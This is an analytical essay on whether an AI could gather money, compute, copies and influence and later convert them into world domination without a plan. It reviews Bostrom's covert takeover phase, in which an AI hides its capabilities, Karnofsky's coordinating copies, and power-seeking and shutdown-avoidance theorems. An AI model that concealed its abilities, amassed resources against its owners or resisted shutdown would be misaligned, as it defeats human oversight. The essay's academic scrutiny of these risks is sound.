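# Converting general-purpose resources into decisive strategic advantage without a detailed plan

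## The claim and what it assumes

Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence think that an AI system could take control of the world without knowing beforehand how it would do so. The system would first gather general-purpose resources, which help with almost any aim: money, computing power, running copies of itself, and influence over people. Later, as openings appeared, it would convert these into whatever capabilities it turned out to need to take control. The disagreement is about how much an agent has to know before it can convert such resources into a particular capability or outcome.

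Suppose a shipping company hands its operations to an AI system, which does the job well. Ten years later, the system manages forty billion dollars, leases several large data centres, runs two hundred thousand copies of itself, and advises ministers in a dozen countries who have come to rely on it. It also has a goal that it could achieve most fully if nobody could overrule it. It has no list of steps or date for reaching that position, and it does not know which of its assets will matter. Some readers will think the system is already most of the way to a decisive strategic advantage, while others will think it has only accumulated resources and has not started to pursue one.

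### Decisive strategic advantage

The position that the system lacks is called a decisive strategic advantage. Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the exact term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means a lead in technology and other capabilities large enough to achieve complete world domination. An agent that used this advantage to the full would create a singleton, which Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. *Superintelligence* also counts a world democracy, or a set of global norms with effective enforcement, as a singleton. An agent can have the advantage without creating a singleton. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive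 military advantage from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only nuclear power, but it did not use its monopoly to set up a world government.

A decisive strategic advantage is hard to achieve, and what it requires changes over time. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may be much harder than threatening destruction. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a state that wants to dominate nuclear powers would need an advantage that undermines their ability to threaten retaliation. Pimpale finds Bostrom's wording too broad to test against cases and proposes a narrower standard: the ability, and the plausible political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. Including political will departs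 from Bostrom, who treats having the advantage and using it as separate matters.

Nobody has a detailed plan for gaining a decisive strategic advantage, so an AI without such a plan would be in the same position as the people who worry about it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that considers a state racing for superintelligence, still lists what a decisive strategic advantage would look like among its open questions.

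### Bostrom's scenario has a plan in it

Bostrom names six skills, which he calls superpowers, that would help a machine to reach such a position. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, summarised them in *Superintelligence 8*:

- intelligence amplification, with which the system improves itself
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals against opposition
- social manipulation, for winning human support
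- hacking, for taking money and computing power
- technology research, for building military force and surveillance
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on everything else

A system has a "superpower" here only if its ability at the task substantially exceeds that of the rest of global civilisation combined, so at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. Bostrom also thinks that a system could convert some of these skills into others. A system that excels at amplifying its own intelligence could use that skill to acquire the other five, and one that excels at strategy could use it to obtain an upgrade.

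His takeover scenario has four phases. In the first, human researchers build a "seed" AI and initially do most of the work of improving it. In the second, the seed AI becomes better at AI design than they are, and its improvements compound until it has all the superpowers. In the third, covert phase, it hides how capable it has become, behaves cooperatively, and collects money, computing power and human helpers. In the fourth, it is strong enough to no longer need secrecy and acts openly.

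In Bostrom's scenario, the covert phase begins with the system using its strategizing skill to develop a robust plan for achieving its long-term goals. It then gathers resources to carry out that plan. Only the system knows what the plan is. Bostrom does not know himself, and he warns readers against fixating on concrete details. He expects that a superintelligence would think of a better plan than any human could.

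In the no-plan version, the machine doesn't have a detailed plan either. In one way that is a weaker assumption, since it doesn't require a mind that can foresee the course of a long contest with humanity. But I think the claim then faces a different difficulty.

Without a plan, the shipping company's AI cannot estimate how much money it needs or decide what to buy. It can only collect assets that may or may not be useful in a situation it has not yet modelled, and it has to avoid exposure for as long as it searches for a plan. Gathering resources before deciding how to use them is also slow. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect a superintelligence to gather resources whatever its goals, but also to prefer fast plans to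 slow ones, because a plan that takes a week leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong.

### Predicting a win, knowing the way, having a plan

Much of the confidence that an AI would win by some unknown route comes from a comparison with chess. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky says he has no idea what move Garry Kasparov will make next, and would make the same guess for a weaker grandmaster in the same position. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction that the game will end in one of the positions where Kasparov has won. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about the chess program Stockfish and extend it to AIs acting in the world, arguing that as a system gets smarter, its moves become harder to predict but its success becomes easier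 to predict.

That is right about chess, but it concerns what the spectator can predict. In Yudkowsky's other example, a visitor to a strange city gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor cannot guess a single turn, yet confidently expects to arrive. Yudkowsky notes that the visitor is assuming the friend wants to get there, can plan well enough, and knows the city. A friend who knows the city knows how to reach the airport. The visitor's ignorance of the route is no evidence that the friend could get there without knowing it.

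Knowing the way is also different from having a detailed plan, which is a sequence of steps fixed in advance that depends on specific predictions about how the world will respond. The driver has no such sequence and takes another street if one is closed. Stockfish is closer to the disputed case. It searches afresh from each new position instead of settling the whole game at the first move, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that even Stockfish does not work out everything that follows from the rules. Improvising means choosing each step in light of what one has just observed, with a goal but no fixed sequence, and a good chess program can beat any human player this way.

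But Stockfish has the complete rules, a full view of the board and a reasonably good way to judge positions. The shipping company's AI lacks the first two and may lack the third. It is more like a driver in an unfamiliar city with a full tank and no map, who usually reaches the airport anyway by following signs and asking for directions. The chess example doesn't show whether an AI seeking world domination would find similar guidance along the way.

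### Resources plus skill, or foresight in every domain

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who now works at the AI company Anthropic, makes the case for general-purpose resources in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky assumes AIs that can do about what a human can do when working remotely from a computer, without superpowers. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky puts that at 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent hardware to run more copies. Karnofsky thinks a population like that would probably "find some way" to make itself secure and then gather enough resources to overpower civilisation.

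Karnofsky sketches some possible routes to takeover, but the worry does not depend on any one of them. It does depend on a large premise, that the AIs coordinate with one another against people. In a July 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he guessed that coordination between AIs at different companies might be one of the main obstacles to takeover. The same interview describes what is probably the limiting case of takeover without a plan, in which an AI might do best simply to be helpful and harmless and wait while people put it in charge of more and more.

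The opposing view is that resources can only be converted in specific ways, such as turning money into a working factory or acquaintances into votes in a particular parliament, and that each conversion takes foresight about its domain. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue that no amount of intelligence yields reliable long-range predictions in chaotic systems, where small uncertainties grow exponentially, and that intelligence is much less useful without predictions to plan on. They suspect that some human behaviour is unpredictable in this way, which would make people harder to manipulate. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have likewise argued that unpredictability limits how much a long-range strategist can gain from extra intelligence. Pimpale's survey of criticisms also includes practical obstacles. A new weapon may need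 power, physical experiments and other slow or costly inputs, armed forces may struggle to integrate it, and it may not work in the field.

Several readers of Heninger and Johnson were not persuaded. One replied that people deal with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by developing ways to handle whatever weather comes. Another said that a capable planner would choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. These replies narrow the dispute but don't settle it. The side that thinks resources suffice believes they do so only when they come with skill, and that this skill is general enough to master a new domain when the need arises. The other side thinks it is often too late to start learning by then.

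### Davis's elephant

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubts that the skill would bring so much power. Bostrom argues from the observation that humans came to dominate Earth because their mental faculties were slightly greater than those of other animals. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, answers that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not control their lives. Power might stay flat over long stretches of increasing intelligence and jump at one point. If so, the one jump on record is poor evidence for another above the human level.

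Davis also accuses Bostrom of assuming that great intelligence brings "virtual omnipotence". MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* objects that Bostrom never claims this, and the objection is fair. But the question about the elephant doesn't depend on omnipotence. A participant in Grace's reading group suggested a different explanation of the human case, that people became powerful because they got better at storing and passing on knowledge, and that general intelligence may not have been the key. If so, an AI that has learned from human writing starts with much of what made humans powerful, but only the part that people wrote down.

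### The links in the chain

For the claim to hold, the AI must gather resources, exchange them for what it turns out to need, steer towards its goal, learn the local facts that steering requires, and outpace its rivals. Modest doubts about these five conditions compound. If each has an 80% chance of being met, assuming the earlier ones are, the whole claim has about a 33% chance of being true. At 95% each, the figure is about 77%. This calculation can also make the claim look weaker than it is, because a condition may be met in any of several ways, and meeting one can help with the next. For example, extra copies of the AI can gather local facts.

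People disagree about how much the AI would have to gather. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Diego Caleiro argued that a well-chosen fraction of the world economy could be enough, even if it were less than half. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that a team that started with a billion dollars would hold only a modest share of world output even after a ten-thousandfold rise in productivity.

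Exchange depends on fungibility, which is how easily a resource that works in one area can be used in another, and fungibility depends partly on other people. When a member of the reading group worried about a trading AI that accumulated trillions, another answered that the world would close the stock markets before it let one actor become so dominant. A resource's value can also rise suddenly. Christiano imagined a company whose share of the world's resources jumps from 0.01% to 90% because AI research capacity has become what matters most, though he thought this was not too likely.

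Without a detailed plan, the AI must notice when events are going the wrong way, correct course, and avoid mistakes that it cannot undo. One of Heninger and Johnson's readers observed that control over a chaotic system lasts only as long as the intervention continues. Good corrections also require facts about particular people, places and moments, like those Yudkowsky's driver knows about the city. Many of these facts are in no database. Davis remarks, for example, that an AI that came across as completely amoral would be at a great disadvantage in manipulating people, so it would need a good grasp of what they consider moral.

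All this takes time, and meanwhile other agents are also learning, watching and gathering resources. Because the advantage is relative, the AI can grow every year and still fall behind. Writers disagree about whether an AI with an early lead would stay ahead of a coalition of everyone it threatens.

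## Why an agent would gather resources before choosing a use for them

An agent that has not decided what it needs can still have a reason to save. The reason starts from something close to a truism: if an agent gains new courses of action and loses none, the best result it can expect does not get worse. Write $F$ for the set of policies open to the agent at first, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and $F'$ for a larger set that includes them all. Then

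$$\max_{\pi \in F'} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in F} V(\pi),$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the expected value of following policy $\pi$. The proof takes one step. The best policy in $F$ is still there in $F'$, so the agent can fall back on it and ignore everything new.

Cash can be worth holding before an agent knows how best to spend it. Suppose the shipping company's AI can afford one new data centre and has two countries to choose from. One of them will soon ration electricity, and as far as the AI can tell, each is equally likely to be the one. The centre will be worth 10 in the country with power and nothing in the other. If the AI builds today, it can expect 5. If it waits until the rationing starts, it gets 10. The difference of 5 is the option value of the cash, meaning the value of keeping both choices open until the AI knows more. The AI should be willing to pay up to 5 for the delay. This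 assumes that the news will arrive in time and that the AI will then know how to get a data centre built.

### What "at no cost" leaves out

Money is almost free to hold, because a bank balance mostly leaves its owner's other options open, but few other resources are like this. While the AI waits for news about the rationing, it loses whatever the centre would have earned, and a competitor may take the better site. Hardware needs electricity and repairs and goes out of date, whether or not anybody has found a use for it, and running two hundred thousand copies costs money every hour.

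The reactions of other people do more damage to the argument, because they undermine its one step, that the agent can ignore what it has gained and carry on as before. If a government opens an inquiry once the AI's holdings pass a certain size, the AI can no longer carry on as before, and $F'$ does not contain $F$. The AI might then do better with less, even if the extra resources were a gift. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow adds two everyday drawbacks of having more options: choosing among them takes more effort, and having more than one's neighbours can breed resentment and competition.

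### A universe made of regions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modeled what an agent would take if these drawbacks mostly disappeared. The model divides the universe into regions. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it has put there, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. The agent values the final state of each region separately and picks the strategy with the highest total value. A resource is anything that makes actions possible, so a technique for making steel counts as well as the ore.

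Benson-Tilsen and Soares show when an agent would take resources even from regions it doesn't care about. They call a course of action a "cheap lunch" if it returns the resources needed to start it and yields something extra, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than was used to make them. If such a region offers a cheap lunch that doesn't compete with the agent's best strategy elsewhere, at least one optimal strategy takes it. If the proceeds would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.

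Mild concern for the region isn't enough to stop the agent from exploiting it. Suppose the agent can achieve a total value of 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and 130 with them. It will exploit the region unless the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth at least 30 to the agent.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the mechanism with a toy example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent can permanently burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, and it can spend a unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. In a region it doesn't care about, it burns every bit or all but one, if there are enough 0s elsewhere to spend the energy on. In a region it does care about, it sets bits to 1 and burns nearly all the others. Inhabitants who preferred some other pattern lose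 out in both places. In the general model, the agent can trade with them, but only as long as trade brings in more than force would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect force to bring in more once an agent has a decisive strategic advantage.

The model is odd support for gathering resources without a plan, though, because its agent has one. The agent chooses its entire sequence of actions and allocations at the start, knowing how every region will respond, and it takes resources because it has already worked out where to use them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this assumes a more or less omniscient agent, and that their model covers other agents only if this agent can predict them. Only the onlooker, who doesn't know the agent's values, can't say what the resources are for, just as Yudkowsky couldn't predict Kasparov's next move.

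David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, raises a different objection in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He argues that the result is mostly about a trade-off between values. The agent strips a region when it cares more about what it can gain from the resources than about the region, and people were already arguing about whether real AIs would have such priorities.

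### Power as average attainable value

A more general treatment comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They work with Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which consist of a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between states with fixed probabilities, and a reward for each state. They define the power an agent has in state $s$ as

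$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) \;=\; \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\,\big].$$

The parts of the formula are as follows:

- $R$ is a reward function, which stands for one goal the agent might have, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over such goals.
- $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward the agent can expect from $s$ onwards if its goal is $R$ and it acts perfectly. The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a reward still counts after each step of delay. An agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 is patient.
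- $R(s)$ comes off the total because the agent is already in $s$ and can do nothing about that.
- $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the goals, so a state that is superb for one goal and useless for the others scores badly.
- The fraction turns a total into an average per step. The discounted weights of all future steps add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and the fraction cancels that growth.

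Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, while an agent that can pick the better of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3. A patient agent that can reach any of $n$ such states has a power of $n/(n+1)$. Each additional state increases power, but by less than the one before. The second adds about 0.17, and the tenth adds less than 0.01.

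In the theorem, an agent can go left or right. Going left opens up a set of possible futures. Going right opens up a copy of that set, with different states playing the same roles, plus some extra futures. If the agent cannot reach either set another way, going right is optimal for at least as many goals as going left. The proof pairs each goal that favours left with one that favours right, by swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies on the right. Some goals that favour right may have no such partner.

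Keeping options open "tends" to be optimal in the sense that it is optimal for at least half of the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues apply a related theorem to shutdown, for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. An agent that has been switched off stays in a single state forever, so staying on is better for most goals. Likewise, in the video game Pac-Man, keeping the player alive is better under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

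"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures, but does not prove, that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Its proofs cover agents that act optimally in finite environments they can observe completely, and the paper states that its results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

### Whose ignorance is it?

In this theorem, as in the model with regions, averaging over goals represents an observer's uncertainty about the agent's goal. The agent itself has a definite goal and knows its environment, and it may have no use for a wide choice of options. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one road leads to a junction from which an agent can reach any of three destinations, while a more direct road serves only two of them. The junction gives the agent more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3 for the direct road. Yet the direct road is best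 for two thirds of goals, because the junction is a detour for an agent bound for either of the two destinations on the direct road.

Suppose the traveller does not yet know where it needs to go and will find out on the way. The average over goals then describes the traveller's own prospects, and the junction is the better choice as long as the detour is short. An AI without a plan is in the same position. It has one final goal but doesn't know which intermediate capability will serve it, and the random $R$ can also represent that uncertainty. Under this interpretation, the formula for power measures option value, which gives the AI a reason to gather resources before choosing a use for them.

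The formula also assumes that once the AI knows what it needs, it will find the best possible way to get it. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues point out that some choice of ticket would win the lottery, but it seems wrong to say that a person buying a ticket therefore has the power to win. They describe an environment with five final states and far more actions than anyone could try. An agent acting at random will soon reach three of the final states, but each of the other two requires one particular action that the agent will almost certainly never choose by luck.

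With rewards between 0 and 1 as before, an agent that knows nothing about this environment has a power of 1/2. Once it has learned how to reach the three easy states, its power is 3/4, and if it knew how to reach all five, its power would be 5/6. This increase comes only from learning what its actions do, without acquiring anything or moving. Until it finds the two rare actions, the agent should also prefer a part of the environment with two easy states to a part with one easy state and two hidden ones, although the standard formula ranks the second part higher. The example illustrates well the view that resources turn into control only through knowledge of a domain, and it comes from the paper that opponents of that view cite most.

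### Power as a choice of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) tries to state the idea without special assumptions about regions or about rewards that add up over time. Tarsney describes a situation by the set of lotteries it makes available. Each strategy gives a lottery, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes, such as a 70% chance of outcome A and a 30% chance of outcome B. An agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that an observer knows nothing about its goals except that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

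How confidently an observer can predict that an agent will choose the larger set of lotteries depends on how "larger" is defined. If one situation offers every lottery that another offers and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it, but isn't certain to, because its favourite lottery may also be in the smaller set. If the extra lotteries extend the smaller set in every direction, so that the agent can make any outcome it likes a little more probable than before, it will almost surely choose the larger set and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Tarsney also compares sets by size alone, ignoring which outcomes they involve. The predictions are then weaker, since an agent may prefer the outcomes in the smaller set.

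Free information never shrinks the set of lotteries available to an agent, because an agent that learns something before acting can still do whatever it would have done in ignorance. Tarsney connects this with I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. This is probably the most useful of the formal results for an AI without a plan. The cash in the data-centre example was valuable only because the AI would learn which country had power before it spent anything.

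Tarsney is more guarded about money, energy and computing power. These resources would extend the set in every direction only if they improved the agent's chances of achieving any end whatever, and Tarsney says that assuming this takes "quite a bit of idealization". That caveat covers much of what the two sides disagree about. Forty billion dollars would raise the chance of most things the shipping company's AI might want, but it may do nothing to make a particular general trust the AI. If the AI turns out to need that trust, the money hasn't extended the set in the direction the AI needs.

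Most real choices also give something up, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can then rank every pair of situations and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. With ten equally likely outcomes, a veto rules out one and leaves each of the others with a probability of 1/9. A boost gives one outcome three times the weight of each of the others, so it has a probability of 1/4 and they have 1/12 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster prefers the veto, which removes the disaster, to the boost, which leaves a 1/12 chance of it. An agent that values only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 1/4 chance of that outcome, to the veto, which gives it 1/9. Which power is greater therefore depends on the agent's goals.

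Only absolute power involves no trade-offs, because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can also bring about any lottery over outcomes. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the argument is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may be relatively uninformative about agents in a crowded world where even the strongest can't hope for that much power, and where seeking power is dangerous and rules out options such as a quiet private life.

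This is a problem for the claim that an AI would gather resources first and work out how to use them later. An AI that has no idea how it would take control would not think it had a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. The theory is therefore more informative about the end of the process, when the AI can see a way to win, than about the long accumulation before it.

Power in Tarsney's sense need not come at anyone else's expense. If everyone in a group would go along with whatever pizza any one of them suggests, each has absolute power over the order. Conflict begins when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

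### Useful to have, worth pursuing

Gallow accepts that power and resources would probably be useful to a superintelligent agent, but says this doesn't imply that the agent will pursue them. A billion dollars might help Gallow achieve many goals, but Gallow isn't trying to become a billionaire, because the time it would take is worth more than the money and the attempt would probably fail. An AI whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop on the way to build up capital.

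Gallow draws an agent's desires at random and asks whether rationality alone makes any option more likely than an even share, such as more than one chance in four when there are four options. Gallow finds that the agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later, but finds no such tendency towards survival, resources or power as such. The preference for more choices later is the one we would expect from option value. The preference for leaving less to chance may discourage an AI without a plan from gathering resources, because relying on finding a use for them later leaves a lot to chance.

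In a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad asks how strongly an agent would pursue power. The argument for catastrophe works only if a wide range of agents would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad would find the money from a bank robbery useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because fairness, the law and other people's welfare matter too. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without wiping out all its competitors, since it may give at least a little weight to the welfare of their people.

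Preserving options is very different from disempowering humanity, and Thorstad thinks the theorems don't show that one leads to the other. An agent that values having options might lose some by disempowering people, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. Even if it gained options on balance, it might not want them enough to cause a catastrophe to get them.

One of Thorstad's objections is to the way Turner and colleagues rely on counting states. In their example, an agent can enter one of two rooms or let itself be switched off, and most goals favour the rooms because being switched off is a single state with no exit. Thorstad replaces that state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move anywhere but which it can never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything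 the agent could do in either room, so by the same theorem most goals favour going to Dreamland and staying there. If this reasoning is right, telling the AI about Dreamland would be an easy way to remove the danger. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would regard Dreamland's states as much the same, then the number of states doesn't determine what agents will do, which also undermines the argument about switching off.

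A defender should probably accept the second conclusion and give up on counting states. Resources matter because they open up futures that differ in ways an agent is likely to care about, unlike a thousand variations on counting sheep. But this reply assumes something about what AIs are likely to care about, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed not to need such an assumption.

Thorstad makes the related argument that counting the ways to shuffle an agent's goals doesn't show which goals it is likely to have. If someone would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, swapping the values of those two options reverses the preference. Once blackmail and murder are added to the options, most ways of shuffling the values favour a crime. This doesn't mean that decent people are decent by luck, because upbringing and learning make some goals far more likely than others.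 Training presumably does too. Turner and colleagues had conceded that designers try to choose good reward functions, though they thought it might be hard to find ones that don't reward bad kinds of power-seeking.

### What defenders can answer

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, expect strong incentives to produce AIs with open-ended goals. Unlike bringing someone a quart of milk, an aim such as "maximise pleasure" sets no time or place at which the AI has enough. They are replying partly to Sharadin, who argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the case for convergence depends on what it means to promote a goal. As they summarise Sharadin's argument, extreme accumulation should be compared with the alternatives, and it does not generally promote a goal better than moderate accumulation. One could add that a specialised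 approach may well work better than either.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that an AI able to do many things at once doesn't have to choose between pursuing its goal directly and gathering resources. Drinking water may matter most for staying alive, but people also look after their health in less urgent ways. Similarly, the shipping company's AI could have some copies take the most direct route to its goal while others build up reserves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't discuss Gallow's paper separately because it mostly concerns single decisions, and they expect dangerous behaviour to arise over a sequence of decisions. This is fair, since gathering resources and spending them later is a sequence, and Gallow does find the tendency towards more choices that defenders would want in sequences.

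All these arguments assume the AI is a consistent maximiser, but it may instead be a bundle of habits that training happened to reward. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a very capable AI would be able to plan, because planning is so useful, and that an AI that plans will notice that resources help. They add that even habits could lead to power-seeking, since training selects habits for their usefulness.

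Their argument about costs is weaker. They claim that disempowering humanity would bring an AI very large benefits, and that the costs would be low because a sufficiently superior AI would find it easy. In response to a similar argument, Gallow objects that a cost is simply something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs low is already assuming something about the agent's desires. A simpler problem is that the argument assumes the point in dispute, which is whether an AI with abundant resources and no detailed plan would find domination easy.

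Defenders may not need a theorem to explain the first part of the process. The shipping company's owners want the AI to make money, and when it succeeds they will ask it to make more. An AI that merely does its job well ends up managing forty billion dollars, whatever its private goals. The theorems matter later, when the owners want to take the money elsewhere and the AI must have some reason to resist. The strength of that reason depends on what else the AI cares about, as Thorstad says.

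### Three contingencies

An agent can have a reason to gather resources without knowing how much to gather. Suppose an AI has one unit of effort to invest and will face one of three equally likely contingencies, but can't tell in advance which. If it prepares specifically for contingency A, it will have a capability of 1 if A occurs and 0 otherwise. If it invests in a general resource, it can convert that resource once it knows which contingency it faces. Conversion loses some of the value, so the AI ends up with a capability of 0.6 in every case.

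| Preparation | A | B | C | Average | Chance of reaching 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised for A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 in 3 |
| General | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | none |
| General, half as large again | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | certain |

On average the general resource is nearly twice as good, so the AI should choose it if partial success is worth something, as it is to a business. A decisive strategic advantage is different, because falling a little short may leave the AI no better off than falling far short. If success takes 0.8, a unit of the general resource always gives the AI some capability but never enough to win, while the specialist wins a third of the time. An AI that counts everything short of control as failure is like the agent that preferred the boost to the veto, and it should gamble on A.

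Increasing the general resource from 1 unit to 1.5 turns certain failure into certain success, which is the best case for accumulating without a plan. The AI can now succeed without knowing which contingency is coming. But it has to know or guess that 1.5 units will be enough when 1 is not, and it has to spend longer gathering, which gives other people more to notice.

Foresight could have replaced some of the stockpiled resources. An AI that could predict which contingency would arise 70% of the time would win that often with a single specialised unit. How often anyone can predict this correctly depends on the limits of forecasting.

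The general resource's advantage grows with unpredictability. Suppose results are proportional to investment. To be sure of reaching 0.8 with specialised preparations, the AI must invest 0.8 units in each of the three contingencies, or 2.4 in total. With the general resource, it needs 0.8 divided by 0.6, or about 1.33 units. If there are ten contingencies, it needs 8 units for specialised preparations but still only about 1.33 of the general resource.

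However, the general route still requires as many resources as before. The extra contingencies made the alternative worse but left the conversion rate at 0.6. If the rate were 0.1, the general route would also require 8 units, however uncertain the future was. Unpredictability is therefore a good reason to prefer general resources to special ones, but not to expect that they will be enough.

The example also adopts Tarsney's idealisation that the rate is the same in every contingency. This matters most for an AI that cannot list the contingencies. The rate depends on what the AI needs to buy and on who or what has to supply it. In a situation the AI has never considered, the rate might be 0.9 or zero, and at zero a larger stock does not help.

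## What money, computing power, copies and influence can be exchanged for

Political scientists have long debated the fungibility of power, trying to explain why countries with large armies and economies so often fail to get their way. Banknotes are almost perfectly fungible, since any ten-dollar note can replace any other and can buy bread as readily as a bus ride. Much of the debate is about whether power can be used as flexibly.

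### A bridge hand at a poker table

David Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) starts with cases in which predictions based on resources failed. Small allies often steer large ones, and the United States could not get what it wanted in Vietnam despite having far more weapons than its opponents. Baldwin calls this "the paradox of unrealized power". One common explanation is that the stronger side lacked the skill or will to use its resources. Baldwin thinks analysts more often misjudged which resources would be useful. The loser, he writes, "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker", meaning that its resources were strong but unsuited to that contest.

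To avoid this mistake, Baldwin wants analysts to specify the scope of power (what one party is trying to get done) and its domain (whom it is trying to influence). A pleasant smile may be enough to get the boss's attention, but getting a raise may take a threat to quit. Some assets become liabilities when used for a different purpose. Nuclear weapons help a state deter attack, but a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with them would lose. An AI without a plan can't judge whether its resources will suffice, just as an architect can't judge whether the raw materials will suffice before knowing whether the plan is for a birdhouse or a cathedral.

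Baldwin accepts that some resources are more fungible, or easier to use for different purposes, than others. Money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats or promises would rank high. But no political resource comes close to the fungibility that money has in a market. The owner of an oil field can exchange it for a factory because both have a price, but a state that can deter a nuclear attack has no market in which to exchange that ability for leadership of the developing world.

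How freely a resource can be exchanged matters to an agent that wants to gather first and decide later. Baldwin considers it prudent to save money for unknown troubles, because the same money can pay the druggist, the farmer or the bank. Political power is harder to save up, since having more of it for one purpose may mean having less for another. For example, Baldwin remarks that preparing for military domination of the world may make it hard to win people's hearts and minds. An AI that builds up every kind of power at once may find that some kinds undermine others.

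Baldwin also objects to blaming failures on poor conversion, because if every failure by a well-equipped agent counts as a lack of skill, no failure can show that it had the wrong equipment. Baldwin's main target is a formula by Ray Cline, a former senior CIA official, which adds up a country's population, territory, economy and military strength and multiplies the total by a score for strategy and will. The formula gave the Soviet Union 67.5 units of power and the United States 35, partly because Cline gave high marks to countries with clear plans for aggrandisement. It would rate an agent without a plan as much weaker. Baldwin prefers to treat skill as one more resource, with its own scope. On that view, people who argue that an AI's resources would suffice if it were skilled have to say what it would be skilled at.

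### Can force buy anything besides victory?

Robert Art, another political scientist, defended the fungibility of military force and debated it with Baldwin in *Security Studies* in 1999. Art argued that a state that protects its allies can ask for concessions on trade or currency in return, and that military security affects the conditions in which everyone does business. Force can therefore bring gains in areas where nobody could use it directly, even without a market for power. Guzzini (2010), in *Power analysis*, reports Art's further point that leaders have at times formed a rough sense of one another's strength without an exact measure.

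Guzzini replies that a shared estimate of this kind is a convention, which lasts only as long as the parties accept it. In answer to the argument about protection, Baldwin's approach also suggests that such bargains have a scope and domain like any others. A guarantee wins concessions only from a state that fears attack, has no better protector, and would rather make the concession than lose the guarantee. Baldwin proposes to assume that resources are specific to a situation until there is evidence that they are fungible. Guzzini points out that this caution may break analysis into so many special cases that nobody can predict anything or say who governs.

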